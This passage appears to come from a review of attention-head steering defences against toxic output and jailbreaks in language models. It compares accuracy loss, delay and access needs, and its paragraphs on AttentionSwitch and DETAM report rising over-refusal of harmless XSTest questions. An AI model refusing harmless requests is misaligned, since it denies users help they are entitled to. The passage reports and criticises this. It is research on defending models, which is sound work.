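The models lost between 5% and 12% of their original accuracy. Doubling the strength reduced Llama-3-8B's accuracy to 40.6%, a loss of about a fifth. It lowered the toxicity score on ToxiGen only slightly, from 0.183 to 0.168. On ParaDetox the score fell from 0.364 to 0.226, but the fluency rating also dropped, from 1.37 to 0.79.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the heads they steer are largely separate from those used for reasoning. The results hardly support this, since accuracy fell in all 24 settings they tried, including those with only five heads. They didn't measure arithmetic after steering random heads, so we can't tell whether steering the chosen heads does less damage than steering others would. We should expect some loss from a fixed vector, because it is also applied to the tokens of an arithmetic problem.

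AttentionSwitch caused a different problem by making models refuse more harmless questions. With 120 training examples, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly refused 35 of the 250 harmless questions in XSTest (14.0%), up from 19 (7.6%), while its MMLU score stayed at 53.1. Over-refusal rose by about 4 points in each of the other four models, and average MMLU scores hardly changed. A multiple-choice knowledge test is a poor measure of whether a model has become too cautious, so over-refusal needs a separate test.

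Increasing AttentionSwitch's training set from 30 to 120 examples raised the average rejection rate for harmful prompts by about 2.5 points, but it also raised over-refusal from 10.1% to 13.0%. The undefended models failed to give a helpful answer to 0.9% of ordinary instructions, compared with 3.2% after training on 120 examples. In a service where nearly all requests are harmless, those two extra failures per hundred could affect more people than jailbreaks do.

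DETAM had a much larger effect on over-refusal, more than doubling it on XSTest. Li and colleagues also report that editing more heads harms writing most in models without safety training, such as Vicuna-13B. There may therefore be less room to strengthen the defence in these models, which need it most.

### Delay and access to the model

The CausalDetox paper gives two incompatible figures for delay. One table lists the delay from the global vector as under 1%, but the time per response doubled in direct measurements on 50 prompts.

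AttentionSwitch's average delay was small, but the results varied. On Gemma 3 27B, the version trained on 120 examples took 646 milliseconds, compared with 590 for the undefended model. The version trained on 30 examples scaled just as many heads but took 587, so the extra time may come more from the test conditions than from the method. For DETAM, Li and colleagues expect that a small model trained to find the user's intention would remove most of the delay, but they didn't test one.

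All three methods need access to the model's internal activations. Obidov and colleagues assume that the defender hosts the model and that attackers can only send it prompts. That assumption fits a company that serves its own model, or anyone running an open one. A customer who uses a closed model through an API can't edit its attention heads and would have to rely on the provider, or on filters that check the prompt and the response.

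### Deployment, long conversations, other languages and larger models

The papers on CausalDetox, DETAM and AttentionSwitch contain no observations from deployed systems. The closest evidence is DETAM's test on WildJailbreak prompts, which imitate those of real users. A deployed system would also face attackers who adapt to the defence over weeks, and users who rephrase a question after a wrong refusal.

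None of the three papers tests multi-turn conversations either. This matters particularly for AttentionSwitch, which scales heads only while the model reads the prompt. In a conversation, the model's earlier replies become part of the next prompt, and the server may reuse the keys and values it stored while generating those replies. These would be unscaled, and Obidov and colleagues don't say whether that would weaken the defence.

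Wang and colleagues tested CausalDetox only in English and warn that the heads and strengths they chose may not suit other languages. Obidov and colleagues mention that attackers sometimes write harmful requests in other languages, but did not include this among the nine types of attack they tested. ReSeTOX covered 164 languages, but only for translation. Testing the other methods in as many languages would require better classifiers. Hartmann and colleagues cite a case in which Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97.

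AttentionSwitch and TERM have been tested against jailbreaks on models with more than 13 billion parameters. AttentionSwitch raised Gemma 3 27B's rejection rate for harmful prompts from 85.8% to almost 100% without lowering its MMLU score, but over-refusal rose from 2.8% to 6.8%. TERM's improvement on Qwen3-32B was smaller. For toxic text, the largest model in the CausalDetox experiments was Vicuna-13B, and steering had almost no effect on it.
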